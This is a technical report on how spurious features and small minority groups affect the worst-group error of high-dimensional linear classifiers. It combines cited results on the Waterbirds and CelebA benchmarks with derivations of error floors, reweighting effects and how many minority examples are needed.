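# Spurious-feature strength and minority sample size in high-dimensional linear classifiers

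## What is a spurious feature, and what is being asked of the classifier?

A spurious feature is a part of a classifier's input that agrees with the right answer in most of the training data but has nothing to do with what the answer means. The standard example is a set of bird photographs called Waterbirds, where the label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird, and the spurious feature is the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the set by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto water scenes (oceans and lakes) or land scenes (bamboo and broadleaf forest) from another. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. The rest have the opposite background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

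A classifier can score very well on Waterbirds using the background alone. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on this dataset, it correctly labelled every training image and 97.3% of the test images, but only 60.0% of the test images of the kind where it did worst. This failure has little effect on the average because each kind of image is weighted by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a network that got every one of them wrong would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy (our calculation).

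CelebA, the other common benchmark, consists of celebrity portraits. The label is whether the person's hair is blond, and the misleading attribute is gender. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The same kind of network reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in its worst group.

### Groups, errors and training methods

Let y be the label and a the attribute, each either +1 or −1. The core feature is the part of the input that depends on y and predicts it everywhere, and the spurious feature is the part that depends on a. Each combination of y and a is a group, so Waterbirds has four. Examples whose attribute agrees with the label form the majority group, and those whose attribute contradicts it form the minority group. Their sizes are n₊ and n₋, with n = n₊ + n₋. In Waterbirds, n₋ is about 240, or 5% of the images. The goal is a low worst-group error, which is the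 highest test error over the groups. Some training methods use the attribute of each training example, but at test time the classifier gets only the input.

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input x by a weight, adds up the products and predicts the sign of the sum, w·x. This restriction is smaller than it looks, because people often use a large image network by freezing it and fitting a linear classifier, called a linear probe, with the numbers in the network's last layer as input. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) still uses Waterbirds and CelebA to test such probes.

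A problem is overparameterised when it has enough dimensions relative to examples that a linear classifier can fit any set of training labels. A classifier with zero training error is called an interpolating classifier. For the Gaussian model below, *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (Lai and Muthukumar, 2024) states that some linear classifier separates the training data with probability one once d ≥ n, where d is the number of dimensions. Many classifiers then separate the data, and their performance on new minority examples can differ enormously. Among them, the max-margin classifier has the greatest distance between its decision boundary and the nearest training example. It matters because gradient descent on the usual logistic loss, run long enough on separable data, converges to its direction.

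Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training examples, where the loss is a smooth penalty for wrong or low-confidence predictions. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, usually the inverse of its group's share of the data. Undersampling discards majority examples until the groups are equal in size. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the training loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

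### The Gaussian model

Photographs are too messy for exact rules, so most of the theory rests on one artificial distribution. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, write it as

x = (yμ_c, aμ_s) + z,

where μ_c is the core mean vector, μ_s is the spurious mean vector, and z is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each of the d directions. A waterbird on water has mean (μ_c, μ_s), and a waterbird on land has mean (μ_c, −μ_s). The core strength R_c is the squared length of μ_c and the spurious strength R_s is the squared length of μ_s. Their sum is R₊, and R_c minus R_s is R₋.

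The mean vectors can be almost entirely zeros. A model with 100,000 dimensions may have its whole signal in two of them. The other 99,998 still matter because the classifier can use their noise to fit individual training examples.

The Gaussian model leaves out many complications of real data. It was inspired by simulations in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). That paper points out that real groups can differ in more than the sign of an attribute. For instance, one group may have more wrong labels. In a photograph, the label may also depend on the pixels in a much more complicated way than the background does. In the Gaussian model, both features are equally simple and differ only in how far they stand out from the noise.

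The error of any linear classifier on any group follows in three steps. First multiply the input by its label. This turns the core part into μ_c plus noise for every example, and the spurious part into +μ_s plus noise for the majority and −μ_s plus noise for the minority. The classifier is right exactly when its score on this flipped input is positive. Next, a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is itself Gaussian, so the score has mean w·(μ_c ± μ_s) and standard deviation ‖w‖, the length of w. (Here μ_c and μ_s stand for the full d-dimensional vectors, with zeros in the other block.) The error is then the probability that such a score falls below zero:

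error = Q( w·(μ_c ± μ_s) / ‖w‖ ),

with plus for the majority and minus for the minority. Q(t) is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution, the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. It equals 50% at t = 0, 16% at t = 1 and 2.3% at t = 2, and for negative t it is above 50%. The four groups collapse into two, since swapping the signs of both y and a changes nothing. The worst-group error is Q of the smaller of the two fractions.

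Neither d nor the number of examples appears in the formula. They enter only through w, which training has to find from the data.

### The best achievable worst-group error

Split w into its core block w_c and its spurious block w_s. The spurious block adds w_s·μ_s to one group's score and takes the same amount from the other's, so the smaller of the two mean scores is w_c·μ_c minus the absolute value of w_s·μ_s. Any reliance on the spurious feature therefore lowers the worse score. What remains, w_c·μ_c, is at most ‖w_c‖ times √R_c, and ‖w_c‖ is at most ‖w‖. Hence no linear classifier has a worst-group error below

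Q(√R_c),

and the only way to reach it is to set w_s to zero and point w_c along μ_c. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, prove this for one core and one spurious coordinate. The extension to whole vectors, made here, needs only the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Their example has a core mean of 1 and a spurious mean of 2, so R_c = 1 and R_s = 4. The floor is Q(1), or 15.9%. The table compares three classifiers in that setting, with a majority share of 95%, as in Waterbirds. All figures except the floor and the 1.3% were calculated for this report.

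| Classifier | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Both features, w = μ_c + μ_s | 1.3% | 91.0% | 5.8% |
| Spurious feature only | 2.3% | 97.7% | 7.0% |

The middle row is the best possible classifier for the majority group. It is wrong on nine in ten minority examples, but its average error is barely a third of the core-only classifier's, so it is the better choice if average error is the criterion. For this classifier, w = μ_c + μ_s, the fraction inside Q is √R₊ on the majority and R₋/√R₊ on the minority, which is why R₊ and R₋ recur in the theorems. When the spurious feature is stronger than the core feature, R₋ is negative and the classifier does worse than chance on the minority.

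In the Gaussian model, even a more flexible classifier cannot get below the floor. This report's argument uses test data in which all four groups are equally common. Half the inputs of each label then have spurious mean +μ_s and half have −μ_s, so the spurious coordinates carry no information about the label. The best rule of any shape therefore uses only the core coordinates and has error Q(√R_c). A classifier's worst-group error is at least its average error over equally common groups, so it cannot be below Q(√R_c) either. Garg and colleagues suggest that a more flexible classifier could get below the floor. They compare the single linear classifier with two specialists, one for each group, which would both reach 1.3% error in the example, and they argue that a network with separate branches removes the gap of 14.6 percentage points. However, the specialists beat the floor only because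 they are told which group each input belongs to. A clear background reveals the attribute, but whether the attribute agrees with the label depends on the label, which is unknown.

Q(√R_c) is therefore the right benchmark for every method in this model. It does not depend on R_s, so a stronger spurious feature can make the best classifier harder to find but cannot make it worse.

### Two ways to make a feature stronger

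Papers on this subject vary the strength of a feature in two ways, so their numbers are easy to misread when compared. Behnia and colleagues fix the noise variance at 1 and lengthen the mean vectors, so R_c and R_s are the signal-to-noise ratios. In their 2020 simulations, Sagawa and colleagues fix the means and change the noise. Their input has 100 core coordinates, each with mean y, and 100 spurious coordinates, each with mean a. They vary the spurious-core information ratio, which is the core noise variance divided by the spurious noise variance. A high ratio means that the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature. They raise the ratio by lowering the spurious noise and leaving the core noise fixed, because this keeps the best possible worst-group error unchanged.

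To convert from one convention to the other, divide each coordinate by the standard deviation of its noise. In the default simulation the core noise has variance 100, so its standard deviation is 10. After the division a core coordinate has unit noise and a mean of 0.1, and a hundred such coordinates give

R_c = 100 × 0.1² = 1.

The spurious noise already has variance 1, so R_s = 100 × 1² = 100. Sagawa and colleagues reach the same result by a shorter argument in an appendix. Nearly all the information about the label is in the average of the 100 core coordinates, which has mean y and variance 100/100 = 1, while the average of the spurious coordinates has mean a and variance 0.01.

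In the notation of the Gaussian model, the best-known simulation in this literature has R_c = 1, R_s = 100, R₊ = 101 and R₋ = −99 (conversion made here). The chance of misreading the attribute from the spurious coordinates is Q(10), less than one in 10²³. The floor on worst-group error is Q(1), about 16%, so the 28.5% achieved by the best reweighted model in the simulation should be compared with 16% rather than with zero.

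The two mean vectors here have equal length in the original units, so the information ratio is R_s/R_c. The simulation's default ratio is 100. The main theorem of Behnia and colleagues requires R₋ ≥ 0, which means the core feature is at least as strong as the spurious one and the ratio is at most 1. The analysis by Lai and Muthukumar has the same requirement. Both papers describe their settings as having strong spurious features, which is correct by their own measure, but neither result covers the default simulation.

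The error floors differ just as much. In one of their simulations, Lai and Muthukumar set d = 100,000 and R₊ = d^0.6/4, split equally between the two features. This gives R₊ = 250 and R_c = 125, so the floor Q(√125) is effectively zero (our calculation), and the errors in that experiment all come from training. Because R₊ grows with d in this design, the task gets easier as d increases, and a falling error curve reflects both the larger dimension and the easier task.

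Dividing coordinates by constants, as the conversion does, doesn't change which errors are attainable, since the weights can absorb the constants, but it can change which classifier training produces. The max-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Multiplying the spurious coordinate by five leaves its information unchanged, but a weight one fifth as large then has the same effect on the score, so the shortest vector relies more on that coordinate. Holstege and colleagues show that the max-margin classifier favours directions in which the data vary widely. They address this by whitening the data, which means rescaling and rotating it until every direction has the same variance. For a linear probe on Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points without any labels for the attribute.

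The floor of 16% therefore carries over exactly from the simulation to the Gaussian model, but a max-margin classifier may behave differently in the two. Dividing the core coordinates by 10 means their weights must be ten times as large to contribute the same amount to the score, while the weight required on the spurious feature is unchanged.

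## With unlimited data, how strong must a spurious feature be to mislead the classifier?

Ordinary training can miss the floor of Q(√R_c) for two reasons. It minimises the average loss, which rewards use of the spurious feature, and it sees a finite sample, so it also fits noise. To look at the first reason alone, hold the dimension d fixed and let the number of training examples grow without limit. The noise then averages out, and the trained classifier depends only on R_c, R_s and the minority share π = n₋/n. (When d is large relative to n, the number of minority examples matters as well as their share.)

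### No minority examples

Start with π = 0. Once each input is multiplied by its label, all the training data form one Gaussian cluster centred on (μ_c, μ_s). Nothing in the data tells the core feature from the spurious one, so training produces the classifier μ_c + μ_s from the earlier comparison, with minority error

Q( (R_c − R_s) / √(R_c + R_s) ).

For R_c = 1, we calculate that the error rate is 25% at R_s = 0.25 and 50% at R_s = 1. When R_s is above 1, the classifier does worse than chance.

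Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive the same direction for the logistic loss in a Gaussian model where two of the four groups are almost absent from training. They also split the worst-group error into the classifier's alignment with the difference between attribute means, which raises the error, and its alignment with the difference between label means, which lowers it. Substituting 2μ_s and 2μ_c for these differences gives the formula above.

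### A small minority share

Now let a fraction π of the examples contradict the pattern. Least squares, which minimises the average of (y − w·x)², has an exact solution in this case. The best w has the form αμ_c + βμ_s, since weight in any other direction would only add noise to the score. After multiplication by the label, the target is always 1. The mean score is αR_c + βR_s on the majority and αR_c − βR_s on the minority, and the noise in the score has variance α²R_c + β²R_s. The expected loss is therefore

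(1 − π)(1 − αR_c − βR_s)² + π(1 − αR_c + βR_s)² + α²R_c + β²R_s.

Setting the derivatives with respect to α and β to zero gives two equations:

α = 1 − αR_c − (1 − 2π)βR_s

β = (1 − 2π)(1 − αR_c) − βR_s.

The first equation gives 1 − αR_c = α + (1 − 2π)βR_s. Put this into the second, and the ratio k = β/α comes out as

k = (1 − 2π) / (1 + 4π(1 − π)R_s).

The minority error is then Q((R_c − kR_s)/√(R_c + k²R_s)), and the majority error is the same except that the minus sign in the numerator becomes a plus. At π = 0 the ratio is 1, which recovers the no-minority case.

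We derived the formula above for worst-group error ourselves, and it agrees with a published one. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, solve the same least-squares problem for four Gaussian groups with a shared covariance. Their π₀ is the share of each of the two minority groups, so π = 2π₀, and they measure strength by the squared distance between group means, which is 4R_c or 4R_s in our notation. Substituting these into their formula gives ours. They also prove that the error falls steadily as the minority share rises towards one half.

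The table shows what happens as the spurious feature gets stronger, with R_c = 1 and π = 0.05. All figures were calculated for this report. The pull, kR_s, is the amount the spurious feature adds to a majority score or subtracts from a minority score, on a scale where the core feature contributes R_c.

| R_s | Coefficient ratio k | Pull kR_s | Minority error | Majority error | Minority error if π = 0 |
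|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 23.5% | 13.2% | 25.1% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 42.3% | 8.1% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 2.05 | 76.8% | 1.7% | 91.0% |
| 25 | 0.16 | 3.91 | 98.9% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.045 | 4.50 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| no limit | 0 | 4.74 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 100% |

The coefficient shrinks because a strong feature needs little weight to have a large effect. Least squares pushes scores toward 1, and a spurious mean vector that is ten times as long moves the score just as far with a hundredth of the coefficient. The pull keeps rising because a stronger feature indicates the attribute more clearly, so least squares can use it without adding much noise to the score.

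The pull levels off once the reading is nearly perfect, because the reading then gives the attribute a almost exactly, and a predicts the label y only imperfectly. The best prediction of y from a alone is (1 − 2π)a, which leaves a variance of 4π(1 − π) for the core feature to explain. The limit of the pull is the coefficient 1 − 2π divided by this variance, or (1 − 2π)/(4π(1 − π)).

A small coefficient on a spurious feature is therefore not evidence that the classifier ignores it. In the table, the classifier with k = 0.045 misclassifies nearly every minority example, while the one with k = 0.86 misclassifies fewer than a quarter.

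### The threshold

Minority error is below one half when the pull is less than the core strength, R_c. At a 5% minority share, a core strength of 1 withstands a spurious strength of up to 1.41, compared with 1.0 if there were no minority examples. A core strength of 4 withstands up to 28.6. The pull never exceeds 4.74 at this share, so no spurious feature can drive the minority error past one half if the core strength is above that. The limit is 24.7 at a minority share of 1% and 2.2 at 10%. For a core strength of 1 to exceed the limit, the minority has to make up about 19% of the data (all calculated here).

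A minority error just under 50% is still far too high to call safe. Even an error well below 50% can be far above the floor. With R_c = 9, the minority error tends to 7.8% as R_s grows, against a floor of 0.13%.

These thresholds are also specific to least squares. Take a very strong spurious feature again, so that the attribute is effectively visible. The log-odds of the label are then

2μ_c·x_c + a·ln((1 − π)/π),

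where x_c is the core block of the input. Logistic regression with unlimited data finds this rule, which has the lowest possible average error. Its pull is half the logarithm, or 1.47 at π = 0.05, where least squares has 4.74. With R_c = 1 the minority error tends to 68% under the logistic loss and to more than 99.9% under least squares (our calculation). The gap widens for rarer minorities. At a share of 0.1%, the core strength needed to stay below one half is 3.5 for logistic regression and 250 for least squares. The least-squares formula is good for seeing how the quantities interact, but its numbers shouldn't be carried over to a classifier trained with the logistic loss.

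Even so, the logistic rule misclassifies two in three minority examples when R_c = 1. Unlimited data doesn't help, because the rule already minimizes average loss.

### Weighting the groups equally

Reweighting the minority and the majority to carry equal total weight sets π = ½ in the formula. The numerator of k is then zero, so the classifier puts no weight on the spurious feature at any value of R_s, and both groups have error Q(√R_c). In the example with R_c = 1 and R_s = 4, equal weighting lowers the minority error from 77% to 16% but raises the majority error from 2% to 16%. Average error on the original mixture rises from 5.4% to 15.9%. Group DRO with unlimited data gives the same classifier in this model.

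The result also holds without Gaussian noise. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari et al., 2024) extends the comparison to a wider family of symmetric distributions, for which ordinary least squares never does better than equal weighting on the worst group.

Reweighting needs correct attribute labels. Stromberg and colleagues study the effect of flipping a fraction of them at random. Suppose that 5% are wrong and the true minority share is also 5%. Half of the examples marked as minority then belong to the majority, and weighting them up gives the true minority about 25% of the total weight rather than 50%. Putting that share into the formula for k gives a minority error of 31% in the running example, roughly twice the floor (our calculation from their expression for the effective share). When half of the labels are wrong, the weights carry no information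 and the result matches ordinary training.

The effect has the same direction on real images. Welfert and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an image network, using a logistic loss with a strong penalty on the size of the layer's weights. On CelebA, worst-group error was 56.7% without weighting and 21.7% with it. The gap was much smaller on Waterbirds, where the retraining images lacked the correlation between bird and background: error was 14.5% without weighting and 10.0% with it. CelebA's groups aren't symmetric in the way the formula assumes, so these results support the general pattern but not the formula's exact values.

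### When the core features determine the label

In the Gaussian model, the core feature is a noisy reading of the label, so least squares also uses the spurious feature, which carries extra information about the label in the training data. The answer to this section's question changes completely without the assumption that the core feature is noisy.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, let a numerical label depend on the observed core features plus independent label noise. The spurious features correlate with the core features but add no information about the label once the core features are known. To measure a model's reliance on the spurious features, Bombari and Mondelli replace an input's core features with an unrelated draw and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. For least squares without regularisation,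 given enough examples for a unique solution, this covariance is zero on average over the label noise, so no spurious feature is strong enough to mislead the model.

Ridge regularisation, a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector, makes the classifier rely on the spurious feature again. Spreading weight over correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on the core ones. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss on data like the training data lies in a range where this reliance is positive and still increasing with the penalty. Tuning the penalty for ordinary accuracy therefore leaves the model partly reliant on the spurious feature.

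When there are fewer training examples than features, even deleting the spurious feature can do harm. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this in noiseless regression. Their example has three core features, z₁, z₂ and z₃, a target y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and a spurious feature s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example is z = (1, 0, 0), for which s = 1 and y = 2.

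Many weight vectors fit one example, and Khani and Liang take the shortest, as gradient descent would. Without s, the shortest vector is (2, 0, 0), with squared length 4. With s, the model can put weight 1 on z₁ and weight 1 on s, which reduces the squared length to 2. But because s is itself made of core features, the second model in effect uses the weights (2, 2, −2) on z, while the true weights are (2, 2, 2).

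The model with s therefore gets the weight of z₂ exactly right, although z₂ never varies in the training data, and gets the weight of z₃ badly wrong. On the test input (0, 1, 0), it predicts the correct value of 2, while the model without s predicts 0. On (0, 0, 1), it predicts −2, while the model without s predicts 0, which is closer to the truth. Removing s therefore hurts a group in which z₂ varies most and helps a group in which z₃ varies most. (One sentence in the paper reverses these two cases, but the paper's later remark that the model with s recovers the second weight agrees with the arithmetic.) In general, the spurious feature helps when it relates to the target similarly in the directions that the training data cover and in those they miss. Khani and Liang show that removing s can do harm even when the data are balanced so that s and y are independent.

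A similar split appeared in a small neural network trained on CelebA to predict whether a person wears lipstick, using a variable for earrings as well as the picture. According to the Stanford AI Lab's account, removing the earrings variable lowered overall accuracy by about one percentage point, from 82%. Accuracy fell for people who wore both or neither but rose for people who wore only one, including those with earrings and no lipstick, whom the original model had classified correctly just 33% of the time.

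The mechanism in the regression example can't occur in the Gaussian model because the model's noise is independent across coordinates. The spurious block is the attribute's mean plus its own noise, so weight on it can't substitute for weight on an unseen core direction. With unlimited data, deleting the spurious block leaves the core-only classifier, which is at the floor. The deletion raises average error, but only because the core feature is noisy.

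If the noise in the core and spurious features were correlated, deleting a weak spurious feature could hurt the worst group too. Suppose there is one core and one spurious coordinate, each with unit noise, and let r be the correlation between the noises. A small weight on the spurious coordinate cancels some of the core noise and lowers the error of every group whenever the spurious mean is less than |r| times the core mean (our calculation).

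## How many minority examples does a high-dimensional classifier need?

With unlimited data, giving the two groups equal total weight was enough to reach the floor of Q(√R_c). But when there are few minority examples and many dimensions, the heavy weight on each minority example magnifies its noise along with its signal. The number of minority examples needed therefore depends on how noisy each one is and how strong the core feature is.

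### The averaging classifier

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for a classifier that needs no optimisation. The averaging classifier multiplies each training input by its label and adds up the results, with a weight c₊ on every majority example and c₋ on every minority example. The sum is its weight vector w. Three totals describe the result:

A = n₊c₊ + n₋c₋

B = n₊c₊ − n₋c₋

S = n₊c₊² + n₋c₋².

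Multiplied by its label, every example contains the same core mean, so the core mean enters w with coefficient A. The spurious mean enters with a plus sign from the majority and a minus sign from the minority, which leaves B. The noise vectors are independent, so their variances add. Hence

w = Aμ_c + Bμ_s + g,

where g is Gaussian noise with variance S in every direction.

The mean score on a new minority example is w·(μ_c − μ_s), which equals AR_c − BR_s plus a small random term from g (more on that term below). The squared length of w is close to A²R_c + B²R_s + Sd, because g has d coordinates with variance S each. Putting both into the general error formula gives

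minority error ≈ Q( (AR_c − BR_s) / √(A²R_c + B²R_s + Sd) ).

The majority error has a plus sign in the numerator. This derivation is ours, as are the numbers below that have no named source.

The dimension appears only in the last term. Each training example adds to w a random vector of squared length about d. That vector doesn't help classify new inputs, but it makes the scores noisier, which pushes both errors towards 50%.

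The name comes from *Minimax Supervised Clustering in the Anisotropic Gaussian Mixture Model*, where Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen (2021) study the equally weighted version on data with no spurious feature. They prove that when the shape of the noise is unknown, no classifier has a better worst-case error rate than this one, up to constant factors. For noise of variance 1 in every direction, they quote a best possible error of about exp(−R_c²/(2(R_c + d/n))). Setting R_s = 0 in the formula above gives Q(R_c/√(R_c + d/n)), which has the same exponent. So without a spurious feature, the total number of examples has to be large compared with d/R_c².

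### Ten minority examples among 200

A good worked example is Lai and Muthukumar's simulation setting, where d = 100,000, n = 200, n₋ = 10 and R_c = R_s = 125, and the floor is effectively zero.

Suppose first that every example has weight 1. Then A = 200, B = 180 and S = 200. The core feature adds 200 × 125 = 25,000 to the mean minority score and the spurious feature subtracts 180 × 125 = 22,500, which leaves 2,500. The length of w is about 5,390, so the ratio of the mean score to the length is 0.46 and the minority error is about 32%. On the majority, the two contributions add up to 47,500 and the error is practically zero.

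Weighting each example by the inverse of its group's size gives c₊ = 1/190 and c₋ = 1/10. Then A = 2 and B = 0, so the spurious contributions cancel. The mean score is 250 for both groups, the length of w is about 105, and the error is about 0.9% in both groups.

The next table keeps everything else fixed and varies the spurious strength.

| R_s | Minority error, equal weight per example | Minority error, inverse-frequency weights |
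|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 62.5 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| 125 | 32% | 0.9% |
| 139 | 50% | 0.9% |
| 250 | over 99.9% | 0.9% |

The 50% point follows from the numerator of the formula. With equal weights the minority error is below one half only if

R_s/R_c < n/(n₊ − n₋),

which is 1.11 when the minority makes up 5% of the data. Neither d nor the absolute number of examples matters for this threshold. More dimensions bring an error of 10% up towards one half and an error of 99% down towards it, but they never move an error across. Least squares with unlimited data had a more generous threshold (1.41 for a core strength of 1) because it can lower its coefficient on the spurious feature, which the averaging classifier can't do.

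More majority data makes the unweighted classifier worse on the minority. With 1,990 majority examples instead of 190, and the same ten minority examples, its minority error rises from 32% to 47%.

In the first two rows, inverse-frequency weights do worse than equal ones because the spurious feature is too weak to do much damage and the heavy weights on ten examples add a lot of noise. If d is large and R₋ is positive, the minority error is lowest when a minority example has R₊/R₋ times the weight of a majority example. This is because a minority example adds R₊ to the mean minority score and a majority example adds R₋, while both add the same amount of noise. At R_s = 62.5 the best ratio is 3, which gives an error of 0.2%. The best ratio grows as the spurious strength approaches the core strength. Once this ratio passes n₊/n₋, which happens at R_s = 112.5 in the example, inverse-frequency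 weights are best for the worst group, since anything heavier makes the majority the worse group.

### The minority-count rule

With inverse-frequency weights, the error of both groups is

Q( R_c / √(R_c + (d/4)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)) ).

When the majority is much larger than the minority, 1/n₊ is negligible. Setting the error to a target Q(t) and solving for n₋ gives

n₋ ≈ t²d / (4R_c(R_c − t²)),

or simply t²d/(4R_c²) when the core feature is strong. For an error of 1%, t is 2.33. The table shows the count for d = 100,000, rounded up, with an unlimited majority.

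| R_c | Minority examples for 5% error | Minority examples for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 928 | 2,949 |
| 30 | 83 | 184 |
| 125 | 5 | 10 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 |

The number of minority examples needed is proportional to the dimension and, for strong core features, inversely proportional to the square of the core strength. A weak core feature requires many more examples than this scaling suggests, because the target error is then close to the error floor. With R_c = 1, the floor is 15.9%, and reaching an error of 20% in 100,000 dimensions takes about 61,000 minority examples.

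At the other end of the table, a single minority example is enough. The average of the majority examples is close to μ_c + μ_s, and the minority example is μ_c − μ_s plus noise. Adding them cancels μ_s and leaves twice the core mean plus the noise of one example. If the core feature is strong enough, it stands out from that noise.

The formula matches the one for data without a spurious feature when the spurious-free dataset has 4n₊n₋/n examples. In the worked case, the imbalance therefore reduces the effective sample size from 200 to 38. All 200 examples would count if the groups were equal. With only ten minority examples, even an unlimited majority would raise the effective sample size only to 40.

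Adding majority examples therefore soon helps very little. Raising n₊ from 190 to infinity lowers the error only from 0.9% to 0.7%, while adding ten minority examples lowers it to 0.06%.

Without weights, and with equally strong features, the classifier needs many more minority examples. For large d, it needs about t√(nd)/(2R_c), which grows with the size of the whole dataset. In the worked example, getting the minority error below 1% takes about 48 minority examples out of 200, compared with 10 under inverse-frequency weights.

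### When does the spurious strength matter after all?

The weighted formula lacks R_s only because its derivation left out a random term. The noise vector g happens to overlap with the mean vectors, which changes the mean minority score by g·(μ_c − μ_s). This change has standard deviation √(SR₊). The length of w is at least about √(Sd), so the argument of Q changes by at most about √(R₊/d).

In the worked example the shift is 0.05, enough to move the weighted error between about 0.8% and 1.0% from one training set to another. At R_s = 10,000 the shift is about 0.3, and it reaches 1 only when R_s is comparable to d. A shift of 1 raises the worst-group error from 0.9% to about 8%, but by then the spurious feature is 800 times as strong as the core feature. The overlap with μ_s helps one group exactly as much as it hurts the other, so the worst-group error rises whether the overlap is positive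 or negative.

This tolerance depends on exact cancellation, B = 0. The weights in the averaging classifier give B = 0 by construction, but the coefficients of a classifier that has to fit its training data depend on that fit.

### From averages to interpolating classifiers

Few people train an averaging classifier, so the rule is useful only if it also holds for classifiers trained by gradient descent. The max-margin classifier's weight vector is also a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label and a non-negative coefficient. The examples with positive coefficients, called support vectors, lie exactly on the margin. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) shows that with Gaussian inputs and d of order n log n, every training example is a support vector with high probability. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020) prove a similar result for Gaussian clusters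 in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*. When every example is a support vector, the max-margin classifier is the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of exactly 1 on the correct side.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) bounds how much the coefficients of the max-margin classifier can differ. Suppose all inputs have about the same length, and their squared length is at least pn times the largest inner product between two of them. If p is at least 3, every coefficient is positive, and the largest is at most 1 + 2/(p − 2) times the smallest. This bound is 3 at p = 3 and 1.25 at p = 10. As p grows, the classifier approaches the plain average. Ordinary training in this regime therefore can't give minority examples anything close to the 19-fold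 weight that cancels the spurious pull in the worked example.

The worked example doesn't satisfy the condition of Frei and colleagues, which would take about six million dimensions. A direct calculation shows how far its interpolator is from the average. In high dimensions the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier can raise one example's score by 1, without affecting the others much, by adding about 1/d times that example. The shared signal already gives each example the mean score of its group, and the example's own noise has to supply the rest. Its coefficient is therefore about

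(target score − mean score of its group) / d.

Every example has a target of 1, but the shared signal contributes 0.32 for majority examples and only 0.02 for minority examples. The rest has to come from each example's own noise, so the coefficients on minority examples are 1.44 times as large as those on majority examples. The interpolator's minority error is about 26%, compared with 32% for the plain average.

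### Matching bounds for the interpolator

To put more weight on the minority, an interpolator needs a higher target for it. Lai and Muthukumar analyse the shortest w that satisfies

w·x = y/Δ

for every training example, where Δ is Δ₊ for the majority and Δ₋ for the minority, both between 0 and 1. A smaller Δ₋ gives the minority a higher target score. Behnia and colleagues show that, in sufficiently high dimension, training with the VS-loss leads to this same classifier.

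The bounds hold when R_c ≥ R_s, the majority is at least half of the data, and a large enough constant C satisfies four conditions. With δ as the allowed probability of failure, they are:

- n ≥ C log(1/δ)
- R_c ≥ Cn log(n/δ)
- d ≥ CR₊n
- d ≥ Cn² log(n/δ)

The last two conditions ensure that the examples are nearly perpendicular, as in the theorem of Frei and colleagues. The inner product of two majority examples is about R₊ plus a random term of order √d, and n times each of these terms must be small compared with the squared length d.

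The second condition is more restrictive. With n = 200, it requires a core strength above 1,000, so the theorem covers only tasks in which the core feature is almost free of noise. The condition seems to be needed to control noise terms when the minority may be tiny. One of the paper's lemmas uses it for this purpose but does not require it when the minority is a fixed fraction of the data.

Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the minority error is at most exp(−C₁E) and at least C₂exp(−C₃E), where

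E = (α₋n₋R₊² + α₊n₊R₋²) / d,

α₋ = (n₋/Δ₋²) / (n₊/Δ₊² + n₋/Δ₋²),

and α₊ = 1 − α₋. For the majority error, R₊ and R₋ trade places. The constants do not depend on the problem's parameters. Because the upper and lower bounds share the same exponent E, the dependence on the number of examples, the signal strengths and the dimension is correct up to a constant factor in the exponent.

The averaging classifier explains where E comes from. With c₊ = 1/Δ₊ and c₋ = 1/Δ₋, the fraction α₋ is the minority's share of the noise total S. The mean minority score AR_c − BR_s can also be written as n₊c₊R₋ + n₋c₋R₊. For large d, the square of the number inside Q is then

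(n₊c₊R₋ + n₋c₋R₊)² / (Sd).

Squaring the sum of the two terms and dropping the cross term gives exactly E. If neither term is negative, dropping the cross term reduces the square by at most a factor of two, which the constants absorb.

This is also why the requirement R_c ≥ R_s can't be dropped. When the spurious feature is stronger, R₋ is negative and the two terms oppose each other, but squaring them separately removes the sign. The exponent E would then imply a low error for an unweighted classifier that gets nearly every minority example wrong. The theorem is also too imprecise to determine details such as the best value of Δ₋, since a factor of two in the exponent can outweigh the difference between two sensible choices.

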